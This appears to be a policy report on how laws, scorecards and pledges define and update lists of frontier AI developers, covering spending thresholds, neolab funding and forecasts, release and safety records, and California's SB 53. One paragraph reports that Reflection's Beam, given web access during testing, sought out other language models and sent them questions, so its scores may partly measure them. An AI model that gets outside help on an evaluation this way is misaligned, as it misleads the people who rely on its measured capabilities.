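Some of the missing figures may soon become public, because companies normally have to publish audited accounts when they list their shares. DeepSeek and Moonshot both plan to list in 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*.

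### Regulating companies by what they spend

California's upper tier uses a revenue threshold of $500 million. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose using R&D spending instead. They argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers as companies, whatever the properties of any one model. They compare this to financial regulation, where a bank's duties often depend on its size because its products change quickly.

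Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI R&D in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending counts only if it goes toward developing or training advanced models on large and varied datasets. The work must also have the stated or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above roughly the level of ordinary human thinking. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording as an illustration and say lawmakers could change the amount or count only spending on compute.

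They argue, in part, that training compute has become a poor proxy. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many larger frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If a law referred to dangerous capabilities directly, a company could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

They also point to dangers that don't come from a single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or a disgruntled employee might sabotage a lab's safety systems. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for example if one is a very capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weak model with that knowledge. A law that covers the company can deal with all of these dangers. It can also require regular reports, so nobody has to decide whether an updated model is a new one.

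Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They are probably right, and training costs have also risen more slowly than training compute, but a spending threshold would still need updates. A company that spends $200 million today and increases its spending as fast as the cost of the largest training runs rises would pass $1 billion within two years.

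A high enough spending threshold is a simple way to exempt start-ups and small technology companies, which reduces the pressure on them to sell to a larger rival. It also lets regulators concentrate their limited staff on a few developers. But a start-up with few sales can still exceed the threshold if it has a lot of money to spend. The spending test would cover the hypothetical start-up with $3 billion in funding as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year, while California's revenue test would keep it in the lower tier until 2030.

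A developer could try to split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. But their sample text has no rule on affiliates, so a real statute would need to add one like California's.

### A cheap model and a curious bank

In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on R&D compute as on final training runs. For a company with that ratio, the spending test should give much the same result as the American compute threshold. Its R&D compute spending would reach $1 billion when its final runs cost about $100 million, which is roughly the estimated price of 10^26 FLOP. With salaries included, its spending would reach $1 billion a little sooner.

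Suppose instead that a company copies the leaders, spends $60 million on a final training run and only $150 million on everything else, and its model beats the best one from a year earlier. The company would have to spend almost five times that total to be covered, so a law meant to cover the most capable models would wrongly exclude it. Adding a compute threshold wouldn't fix this, because a cheap model would probably fall below that too, so the law would need a capability test.

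Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could leave out too much if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer, and suggest that society would have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A cheap model close to the frontier is a harder case for them, because they assume that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and a company at the lower end of that range could stay under their threshold.

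The exclusion may not last, because successful labs attract investment. DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in October 2026, according to The Daily Upside. A company with that much money could easily spend more than $1 billion in a year, but by then its first strong model may have been available for months.

The test works better for a large firm that merely experiments with AI. A bank might spend $4 billion a year on AI: $3 billion to use other companies' models, $800 million on its own fraud-detection software, and $200 million on trying to train a general-purpose assistant. Only the $200 million counts, so the bank is far below the threshold. A rule based on total AI spending or on revenue would have included the bank.

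If the bank raised the budget for its assistant to $1.2 billion, the bank would be covered even if the assistant was useless. Ball and Ramakrishnan could defend this, since they want to regulate risky development work and not just finished models. But the bank would not belong on a list of frontier labs.

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* describes Reflection AI, a real company that may be in a similar position. The American start-up makes open-weight models and rents compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year. If nearly all of that compute went into developing models, the rent alone would pass the threshold in the seventh month. Yet Reflection's first model, Beam, scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the fifth-best model scored 54. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so it's also debatable how much Reflection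 "plans" to spend.

Spending is almost as hard to define as compute. If a company buys $2 billion worth of chips and uses them for four years, the purchase could count as $2 billion in the first year or $500 million in each of the four. The sample text doesn't specify which method to use, and under the second, the chips alone would never put the company over the threshold. Many companies also use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and would have to divide the cost between the two.

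### Billions before a strong model

Investors often call such research-led start-ups "neolabs". Radical Ventures counts more than 40, which have raised $40 billion in about three years. The table covers six that FutureSearch follows because they aim at very general AI and have, or expect to have, billions to spend. It separates the better-supported sums from those that depend on unnamed sources, data providers or unfinished talks.

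| Lab | Better-supported funding | Less certain | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion in 2024 and 2025 | $5 billion from Nvidia | $32 billion in April 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion in 2025 | Nvidia's investment of March 2026, amount undisclosed; $5–6 billion under discussion in September 2026 | $12 billion in 2025; at least $40 billion under discussion |
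| Reflection AI | $2.13 billion by October 2025 | About $2.5 billion in spring 2026 | $8 billion in 2025; $25 billion reported |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | – | $5.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | – | $3.5 billion before the investment |
| Discovery Loop | – | "Hundreds of millions" of dollars | Undisclosed |

Most of Safe Superintelligence's funding total depends on one leak. NVIDIA (2026) confirmed that it had made a "substantial investment", without giving the amount, and that its new chips would increase the start-up's compute by an order of magnitude. The $5 billion figure comes from an unnamed person briefed on the deal, cited by Seetharaman (2026) in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*. The total before this investment is also uncertain. FutureSearch adds up rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion, while The Decoder's *Nvidia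 invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* gives about $2 billion in all.

Reports about Thinking Machines varied even more within a few days. In September 2026 The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the planned round at "at least $1 billion", citing one person. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, then relayed a new figure of $5–6 billion from the same outlet, with about half coming from Nvidia. The first report wasn't strictly wrong, since it gave a minimum, but anyone who had entered $1 billion in a dataset would have been off by a factor of five or six. The round had also not closed.

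FutureSearch treats only $2.13 billion of Reflection's funding as firmly confirmed. Data providers also list a latest round of about $2.5 billion from spring 2026, which would more than double the total to $4.63 billion. In October, Bloomberg's *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) still mentioned only funding talks.

Funding does give early warning. Bloomberg reported Thinking Machines' $2 billion round in June 2025, almost 13 months before the company released its first model. Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the company released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026. In both cases, anyone keeping a list of frontier labs had about a year to find out who the company was and what it planned to build. Safe Superintelligence raised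 its first $1 billion in September 2024, but more than two years later outsiders still have no model to test.

But funding would let in far too many companies if it were the entry rule. According to Radical Ventures, 13 model developers in North America and Europe, not counting the established frontier labs, have raised at least $1 billion in a single round since the start of 2025. At least three of them don't build general-purpose models. Wayve and Waabi develop self-driving vehicles, and Isomorphic Labs designs drugs.

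A higher threshold would remove some of them but would soon be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence has probably raised more than that on its own.

### When might these labs reach the frontier?

FutureSearch has forecast when each of the six labs will first have a frontier model. A lab that releases models qualifies when one of them is among the top five on a recognised index. For a lab that doesn't, press reports and independent experts must credibly establish that it has a model of that class. The second test is mainly for Safe Superintelligence, which may not release anything before reaching its final goal.

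FutureSearch asked the same four questions about every lab: how much compute it will have at the end of 2028, how much capital it will have raised by then, how many senior people it will have hired from the three biggest labs by August 2027, and when it will have a frontier model. For capital, it started from the money raised so far and lowered most of its estimates because some labs may sell themselves early or get computing credits instead of cash. It gives reasons for each frontier model date but no formula for calculating the date from compute, capital and hires.

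The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. "Never" means FutureSearch gives the lab at least a 10% chance of never having a frontier model. Compute is measured by the electrical power that the chips and their data centres need, in gigawatts (GW).

| Lab | First frontier model, median | Range | Compute at end of 2028, median | Capital raised by end of 2028, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
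| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 GW | $12.5 billion |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 GW | $7.6 billion |
| Thinking Machines Lab | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 GW | $8.8 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 GW | $4.5 billion |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 GW | $6.5 billion |
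| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 GW | $2.6 billion |

These are one organisation's forecasts, and the ranges are so wide that the order of the first three labs means little. Funding and compute don't fully explain the median dates. Thinking Machines is expected to have about three times Safe Superintelligence's compute but has a later median date, partly because it is concentrating on products for businesses. FutureSearch is also slightly sceptical of Thinking Machines' compute plans. Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, starting in early 2027, and the forecast has the lab just below one gigawatt almost two years after that.

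A place in the top five is much harder to get than a place on most frontier lists. Thinking Machines briefly passed the 12-month capability bar in 2026, more than five years before the median forecast date for it to enter the top five. The forecasts therefore don't show when these labs will meet a looser standard, though that should happen sooner.

The latest dates partly reflect what leaderboards can measure, so a company could have a late date without failing. AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, is building models that predict how an environment will change, and a breakthrough there might not show up on a text benchmark. Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver, wants its systems to learn from their own experience instead of human data.

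FutureSearch's author concludes that people who fund these labs must expect progress in language models to level off. He helped write the timelines behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six labs has "anything serious". If he is right, dates in the late 2030s are hard to interpret, because superintelligence would already exist by then.

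The investor Radical Ventures cites OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier from nothing, and sees a similar opening for labs with a different research idea. In its best case, a lab follows Anthropic by raising tens of billions of dollars and joining the leaders. In the middle case, a larger company buys the lab for its staff and technology, and in the worst case, it runs out of money. Radical has a financial interest in this argument because it invests in several such labs and co-led Discovery Loop's first round.

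OpenAI and Anthropic are also examples chosen because they succeeded, and both started before the leading labs were spending billions. Moonshot and DeepSeek are more relevant to a newcomer today. Both have come within about six months of the best closed models with far less compute than their American rivals.

The two sides disagree less about the odds of success than about what a small chance is worth. Radical itself expects most neolabs to fall short of the frontier. But if an investor buys in at a valuation of $12 billion and sees a 10% chance that the company will be worth $300 billion, its expected value is $30 billion, even if it is worth nothing in every other case. The investor can therefore justify the investment by believing only that the leaders might not pull far ahead of the other labs.

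FutureSearch gives Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Thinking Machines each at least a 10% chance of having a frontier model by July 2028. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be at least 27%. They probably aren't independent, because all three rely on Nvidia and on investors' enthusiasm for AI, so the true figure may be lower. It is still too high for someone keeping a list of frontier labs to ignore the three until FutureSearch's median dates for them, in 2031 and 2032.

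## How much of a release record should be required?

One released model that outsiders have tested should normally be enough to put a newcomer on a frontier list. A second generation makes the company's position more certain, but it can take months to arrive, and the first model may already be dangerous. Whether the company also needs a good safety record depends on whether being listed benefits or burdens it.

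### What a second generation adds

Thinking Machines has released four models since July 2026, and Reflection has released one. The scores below come from the Artificial Analysis index in October and November.

| Model | Developer | Released | Weights at release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 15 July 2026 | Open | 25 |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | 30 July 2026, after a preview on 15 July | Open | 26 |
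| Beam | Reflection | 16 October 2026 | Open | 30 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 5 November 2026 | Closed | 31 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | By 21 November 2026 | Open | 20 |

None of them is close to the top five models, which all scored at least 54. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reported higher scores at launch, 41 for Inkling and 40 for Inkling-Small, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its index.

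A single good score can be luck, as Inkling-Small's narrow pass of the 12-month capability bar may have been. A later model is another test of the lab's ability, provided the model is really new. Inkling-Small is only partly new. According to *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), Thinking Machines changed the training data and methods but also used Inkling as a teacher during post-training. The two models' results are therefore not independent.

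Inkling 2 Small is better evidence that the lab can repeat its results, because in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines attributes the higher score to improvements at every step of training, including pretraining. A list-keeper who wants to measure repeatability should count model generations rather than individual models, since several models from one generation may share most of the same work.

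A second generation can also show whether a lab depends on another developer's models. Thinking Machines says it trained Inkling from scratch, and its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a document for the European market, lists no earlier model that Inkling builds on. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 generated some of the early post-training data. Thinking Machines has promised that its next model will use only its own post-training data, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. Outsiders couldn't have tested that promise in July, but they can now ask the company how it trained the Inkling 2 models.

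The same goes for promises about safety. Two weeks after Inkling came out, Thinking Machines proposed in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) to widen access to its models in stages as the evidence allowed. In November it offered Inkling 2 Small only through its own service at first, and planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete. Customers could therefore use the model before the testing finished, but the company could still have withdrawn it.

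### What Beam established

Before October 2026, Reflection had money and rented chips but no public model. It announced Beam on 5 October and released the weights and post-training recipes 11 days later, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*.

Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the same as for DeepSeek-V3. Reflection then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia chips, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. The release is good evidence that the company can complete every stage of training a large model, which its funding alone could not show.

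It is much weaker evidence that Reflection is near the frontier. The company's own results, reported in Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), put Beam level with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on two coding tests. Beam scored 44.4 on one of them, DeepSWE, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.2. Nobody outside the company had checked Beam's results when it was announced, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). Artificial Analysis later gave Beam a score of 30, confirming that it was well behind.

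Reflection also found that Beam, when given web access, began to look for other language models and send them questions. A test score obtained with web access may therefore partly measure those models.

According to Reflection, Beam's scores were still rising when the reinforcement learning ended, and the company is already training a successor. The next model could therefore be much better, but anyone keeping a list of frontier labs can't count that improvement until someone has measured it.

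### The cost of waiting

If a list had required two generations of models, its compilers could not have considered Thinking Machines until 5 November, 113 days after the company released Inkling. The delay would have avoided listing a developer that qualified for only 12 weeks. But it would have been just as long if Inkling had been far above the bar and able to help people carry out serious attacks.

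Such a delay does more harm when a model's weights are open. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

One reply is that open models trail closed ones by several months, so a dangerous skill should appear first in a model whose developer can still restrict it. Others then have some time to prepare before a newcomer publishes a similar model, which makes a first open release less alarming, but only if people use those months to fix their software. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that open models are already beginning to gain them.

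In its own safety assessment, Thinking Machines relied partly on a similar comparison and concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This was a reasonable test for a model well behind the leaders, but it becomes easier to pass as open models become more dangerous. If every lab used it alone, each new model could add a little risk and then become the baseline for the next. Thinking Machines accepts that the comparison isn't sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's image and audio features or its ease of customisation could make harmful skills easier to use.

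### A lab with nothing to test

Safe Superintelligence has no release record. It published no research in its first two years, and for most of that time its website had little more than a mission statement and a recruitment page, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Several hints in August 2026 suggested that this was about to change. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in the company, said on a podcast that it planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, which has also invested, wrote that he had access to what would be the most important new model of the year, but didn't name the model or its developer. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* also cited a Toronto researcher's post about an unnamed company's model that seemed to draw on 15 years of the researcher's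 writing. No public launch appears to have followed by early December.

These hints are almost no evidence of capability. Baker and Casado both have a financial interest in the company, and nobody published a test result. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* argues that Nvidia would not have invested so much unless it was reasonably sure that the work was promising. But Nvidia has also backed Thinking Machines and Reflection, whose models are far from the best. Globes also expects the company to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's chips, which gives Nvidia another reason to invest.

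The fair entry for Safe Superintelligence in a dataset is "unknown". Listing it as "behind the frontier" would treat its lack of a public model as a low score, although the company has deliberately avoided frequent product releases.

### Strong models that stay private

The best-known labs also have models that outsiders can't test. In summer 2026, the American government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed what it could do. OpenAI released it to the public about two weeks later. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. Anthropic later released them again, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

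Such restrictions hardly affect OpenAI's or Anthropic's place on a list, because their older models already qualify. But a newcomer looks closer to the frontier than it is if the leaders' newest models are missing from the rankings. The Frontier Model Forum's bar also rises later, because its 12-month period begins only when a model comes into wide use.

Newcomers have unreleased models too. When Thinking Machines released Inkling, Axios reported that the company was already training more powerful successors. A public model therefore shows the minimum a lab can do, and that minimum may be several months out of date.

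An outsider can sometimes test an unreleased model without knowing whose it is. Thinking Machines tested early versions of Inkling 2 Small on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha. Anyone who measured Fledge-Alpha then would have had a useful score but no company to attribute it to. Chip orders do identify the company, but they show only what it could train.

Independent testers could close this gap. Four outside organisations examined Inkling before its release, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 before the public could use it. A secretive newcomer could let a similar organisation run standard benchmarks on its private model and publish only the results. A company would have reason to agree if it wanted a place on a list, but not if it wanted to avoid legal duties.

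The law gives outsiders limited help. If Safe Superintelligence, which has an office in Palo Alto, started a training run above the American threshold, it would fall into California's lower tier because it has no revenue. It would have to report serious incidents, but not the run itself or any assessment of the model's internal use. It also would not appear on the official lists in New York and Illinois.

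In Europe, the company might have to notify the Commission before the training run ended, unless it could argue that the duty doesn't cover a model still in research. If the model stayed below both compute thresholds, outsiders would probably learn about it only from a leak or from the company.

### Should a newcomer need a safety record?

A list-keeper should assess a company's capability record separately from its safety record, because some companies do well on one and badly on the other. The capability record shows what the company's models can do, while the safety record shows how the company looks for dangers, what it does about them and how much it tells others.

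Thinking Machines' first release shows what a newcomer can manage. The company had about 200 employees in July. Besides its own tests, it arranged for these checks before publishing Inkling's weights:

- Scale AI looked for ways to misuse the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI tried to obtain help with weapons and cyberattacks.
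- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company also fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous it could become in the wrong hands.

The published results cover much less than the testing did. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) includes scores for FORTRESS, a test of how models handle harmful requests. Inkling scored 78%, compared with 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for Claude Fable 5. But refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can remove them. The tests with refusals suppressed are more relevant, and the card gives only a general conclusion from them.

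A safety condition for admission to a frontier list could encourage labs to publish test results that the law doesn't require. Inkling's pretraining took about a ninth of the American compute threshold and Beam's about a thirtieth, so unless their later training was enormous, neither lab had to publish a transparency report under California law. If customers or investors cared about the list, a lab that wanted to join would have a reason to publish its results anyway. The condition would also protect members of an industry body, who need to trust one another with information about threats, and stop a careless company from advertising its place on the list as a sign of quality.

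But the same condition could leave out the companies that most need watching. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its system card mentioned no safety testing before release. Transformer said that DeepSeek might have done some without disclosing it, and that the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. A strict condition would have kept DeepSeek off the list whether or not it had tested the model, and DeepSeek could have stayed off by continuing to publish nothing about safety testing.

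The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, may have broken California law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report. If the law had counted only companies with a safety record as frontier developers, the missing report would have been a reason to exempt SpaceXAI from having to publish one.

The condition therefore makes sense only where members benefit from being on the list. An industry body can turn away a careless company and so deny it the benefits of membership. For a law, a scorecard or a dataset, a capable model should be enough for inclusion, and the compilers can record missing safety documents beside the company's name.

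Even an industry body shouldn't expect a long safety record from a company with one model. It could ask for the results of tests done before the first release, including any by outsiders, and a written policy on later releases. Thinking Machines had published such a policy within 16 days of releasing Inkling. When a company releases its next model, the other members can judge whether it followed its policy.

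## How far do fixed lists lag behind new entrants?

xAI and DeepSeek waited between 4 and 16 months after their first strong models before independent scorecards graded them. Moonshot has waited 17 months, and neither scorecard has graded it yet. Publication schedules explain only part of the delay. The rest comes from selection criteria and from governments' choices about whom to invite.

### Four newcomers

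The table counts from a company's release of its first model that plausibly beat the best one from a year earlier. For xAI this is Grok-2. The company reported that an early version outranked GPT-4 Turbo on the leaderboard now called Arena. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of OpenAI's scores from about four months earlier, and Arena users soon ranked Moonshot's Kimi K2 as the best open-weight model. Xiaomi's date is the most cautious of the four, because some of its earlier models may also have qualified. The brackets show the number of months from the qualifying release to the company's first appearance on the list, or to early December 2026 if it hasn't appeared.

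| Developer | Started | First strong model | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | December 2024 (4) | December 2025 (16) | Signed, 3 months before Grok-2 |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | July 2025 (6) | December 2025 (11) | Did not sign |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Not listed (17 so far) | Not listed (17 so far) | Did not sign |
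| Xiaomi | First MiMo model in April 2025 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | Not listed (2 so far) | Not listed (2 so far) | Did not sign |

None of the four is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but they may never have applied.

The first three companies each produced a strong model 17 to 28 months after their founding. Anyone tracking them from the start would have had well over a year to prepare.

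Four cases can show that long delays happen, but they are too few to establish a typical delay. These companies are also well known because they caught up, and other newcomers were included sooner. Zhipu AI, for example, signed the Seoul commitments and was in the first Safety Index. Averaging only the finished delays would understate the lag because it would leave out Moonshot, which has waited longest.

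The starting dates are also open to dispute. Moonshot's wait so far would be about five months instead of 17 if it were counted from Kimi K3 in July 2026. Xiaomi's would be almost a year instead of two months if it were counted from MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025.

### A member that stopped competing

Lists can be just as slow to drop a company. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, made a chatbot called Pi and raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. A month later, it and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it described as close to GPT-4. Within two weeks, Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

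Inflection still signed the Seoul commitments that May. By November its new chief executive had told reporters that it would no longer try to build next-generation models. Neither pledge has a procedure for removing a company, so anyone who treats the signatories as a list of frontier labs will still count Inflection.

The Transparency Index dropped Inflection much sooner. It scored the company in its first edition in October 2023 but not in its second in May 2024, which relied on developers to submit reports. A list that asks companies to take part again for each edition tends to lose those that have moved to other work.

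### Three pledges and the leaders of the day

Governments have drawn up three prominent lists of companies willing to make safety promises. The White House commitments of 21 July 2023 covered Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the best models at the time, so no leader was missing. The list did not include xAI, which had been announced nine days earlier and had no model.

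The 2023 text had a different problem. Where it referred to particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then available, and it listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the available ones. That standard was demanding in 2023, but three years later a company could exceed it with a model far behind the frontier.

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The signatories again included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which still had the strongest models. Many of the other 13, such as Samsung, IBM and the South Korean internet company Naver, were well behind them. If this was a list of frontier labs, it wrongly included many companies, but that did little harm because the commitments were voluntary. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't sign. They hadn't caught up with the leaders by then, though all three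 later did.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the first of the three lists with obvious gaps. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. At the start of that month, eight developers had a model within ten points of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Five of them signed, and the three that didn't, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are all Chinese. The accord also includes Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges.

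The pledges did not fall steadily further behind new entrants. In 2023 and 2024 they covered the leaders and tended to include too many companies. By 2026 strong Chinese developers had appeared, but a pledge between the American president and American companies would not include them.

### Where the delay comes from

The simplest cause of the lag is the publication cycle. The Transparency Index published no edition between May 2024 and December 2025, so a company that released its first strong model in June 2024 would have waited 18 months to appear, even if the researchers had wanted to include it immediately. The Safety Index has an early cut-off, so a company that reached Arena's top ten one day after it, in October 2025, could not have appeared until July 2026.

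Moonshot is absent from the Safety Index even though two editions have come out since Kimi K2, presumably because it had no model in the top ten on either cut-off date. More frequent editions would help only if one of the cut-offs fell soon after a strong release.

If a list is based on a government pledge, the delay depends on when the government invites a new developer to sign. A good model doesn't guarantee an invitation, because governments choose companies for many reasons, including nationality and diplomacy. The Seoul organisers invited Zhipu AI before many Western readers had heard of it, but a pledge limited to one country's companies could leave it out permanently.

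Legislation is slower still. The Biden administration first used the 10^26 FLOP threshold in its 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had crossed it (Maldonado, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). California's law took effect 26 months after that order, and New York's will take effect 38 months after it. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites a rule of thumb that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. If that holds, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the time of the order will need only about 1.9 × 10^25 by the time New York's law applies, and an efficient newcomer could match that model while staying below the threshold from the day either law takes effect.

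The best models change much faster than any of these lists. GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch index for almost a year after March 2023. Between o3-pro's release in June 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's in September 2026, nine models took the lead, or about one every seven weeks. The lead changed companies four times, going from OpenAI to Google, back to OpenAI, then to Anthropic and back to OpenAI. Some of these changes were smaller than the measurement error.

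All three companies were already on every list, so someone who ignored all nine changes when updating a list would still have had the right names at the top. The changes matter more for a newcomer like Thinking Machines, which can pass the rising threshold and fall below it again between two editions of a list.

### Four ways to keep up

Under a rolling definition, a new developer qualifies the day its model meets the threshold. DeepSeek would have qualified in January 2025 and Moonshot in July 2025, although someone would still have had to test their models. Maldonado points out that the EU's AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" this way, by comparison with the most advanced models. She wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a similar definition, based on the capabilities relevant to the risks in question, and update it regularly.

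A second method is to review the list on fixed dates. Suppose a list-keeper had checked every 1 January for companies with a strong model. By the dates in the table, Xiaomi would wait about three months, xAI would have waited about five, Moonshot about six, and DeepSeek more than 11 months, because R1 came out three weeks after the review. With quarterly reviews, each would have waited less than three months. For a scorecard or a dataset, this may be the easiest improvement, since the keeper can add a name without redoing all the grades.

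To update a law, lawmakers have to change its definition rather than add names, and they can leave that job to a regulator. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is slow compared with a new model every seven weeks, but much faster than passing a new law.

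The last method is to review the list when a specified event occurs. In Europe, the Commission's scientific panel can issue an alert about a model that meets no numerical threshold. A list-keeper could agree to consider any company whose model meets the standard on two independent indexes or causes a serious incident. Incidents alone are a poor trigger, because a company would join the list only after its model had caused harm.

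None of the four works without data. A rolling definition or an event trigger is only as quick as the first independent test.

### How California lost its quick method

California twice considered letting a regulator update the definition, but ended up with an annual report. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required a state agency to issue new regulations every year on which models the law covered, subject to approval by a new board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, warning in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

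SB 53 at first gave a similar power to the Attorney General. According to an Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis, the bill then allowed the Attorney General to define a "large developer" by regulation from 1 January 2027 and update the definition every year. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have stayed in force until the first regulation.

The Attorney General could not use that power to add developers that had few resources or were significantly behind the frontier, even after finding that they might create a substantial catastrophic risk. In that case, the Attorney General had to promptly send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. The Attorney General could therefore have added a wealthy lab that trains its models efficiently, but not a small start-up with one dangerous model.

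The power had been removed by September. The same committee's later analysis lists its removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped the independent audits planned for 2030. The duty to alert the Legislature promptly about small or lagging developers was also removed. All that remains is an acknowledgement, in the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the state may one day need more legislation to cover these developers.

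### What the Department of Technology has to weigh

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must report to the Legislature on whether to update three definitions, but it can't change them itself. The statute, as given in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, sets an aim for each one. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover those that are well resourced.

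The current definition is hard to reconcile with the second aim because a frontier developer that stops competing, as Inflection did, stays in the category. The Department could fix this by recommending an exit rule, such as removing developers after several years without a frontier model.

Besides consulting the public and looking at federal and international standards, the Department must take three practical considerations into account:

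- how early a developer can tell whether the definition will cover it, ideally before training or deployment begins
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer without relying on the developer.

A compute threshold does well on the first two requirements but badly on the third whenever a company keeps its figures secret. Outsiders can check a benchmark score, but only once the model exists. The Department therefore can't satisfy all three requirements with one measure, and the statute doesn't rank them.

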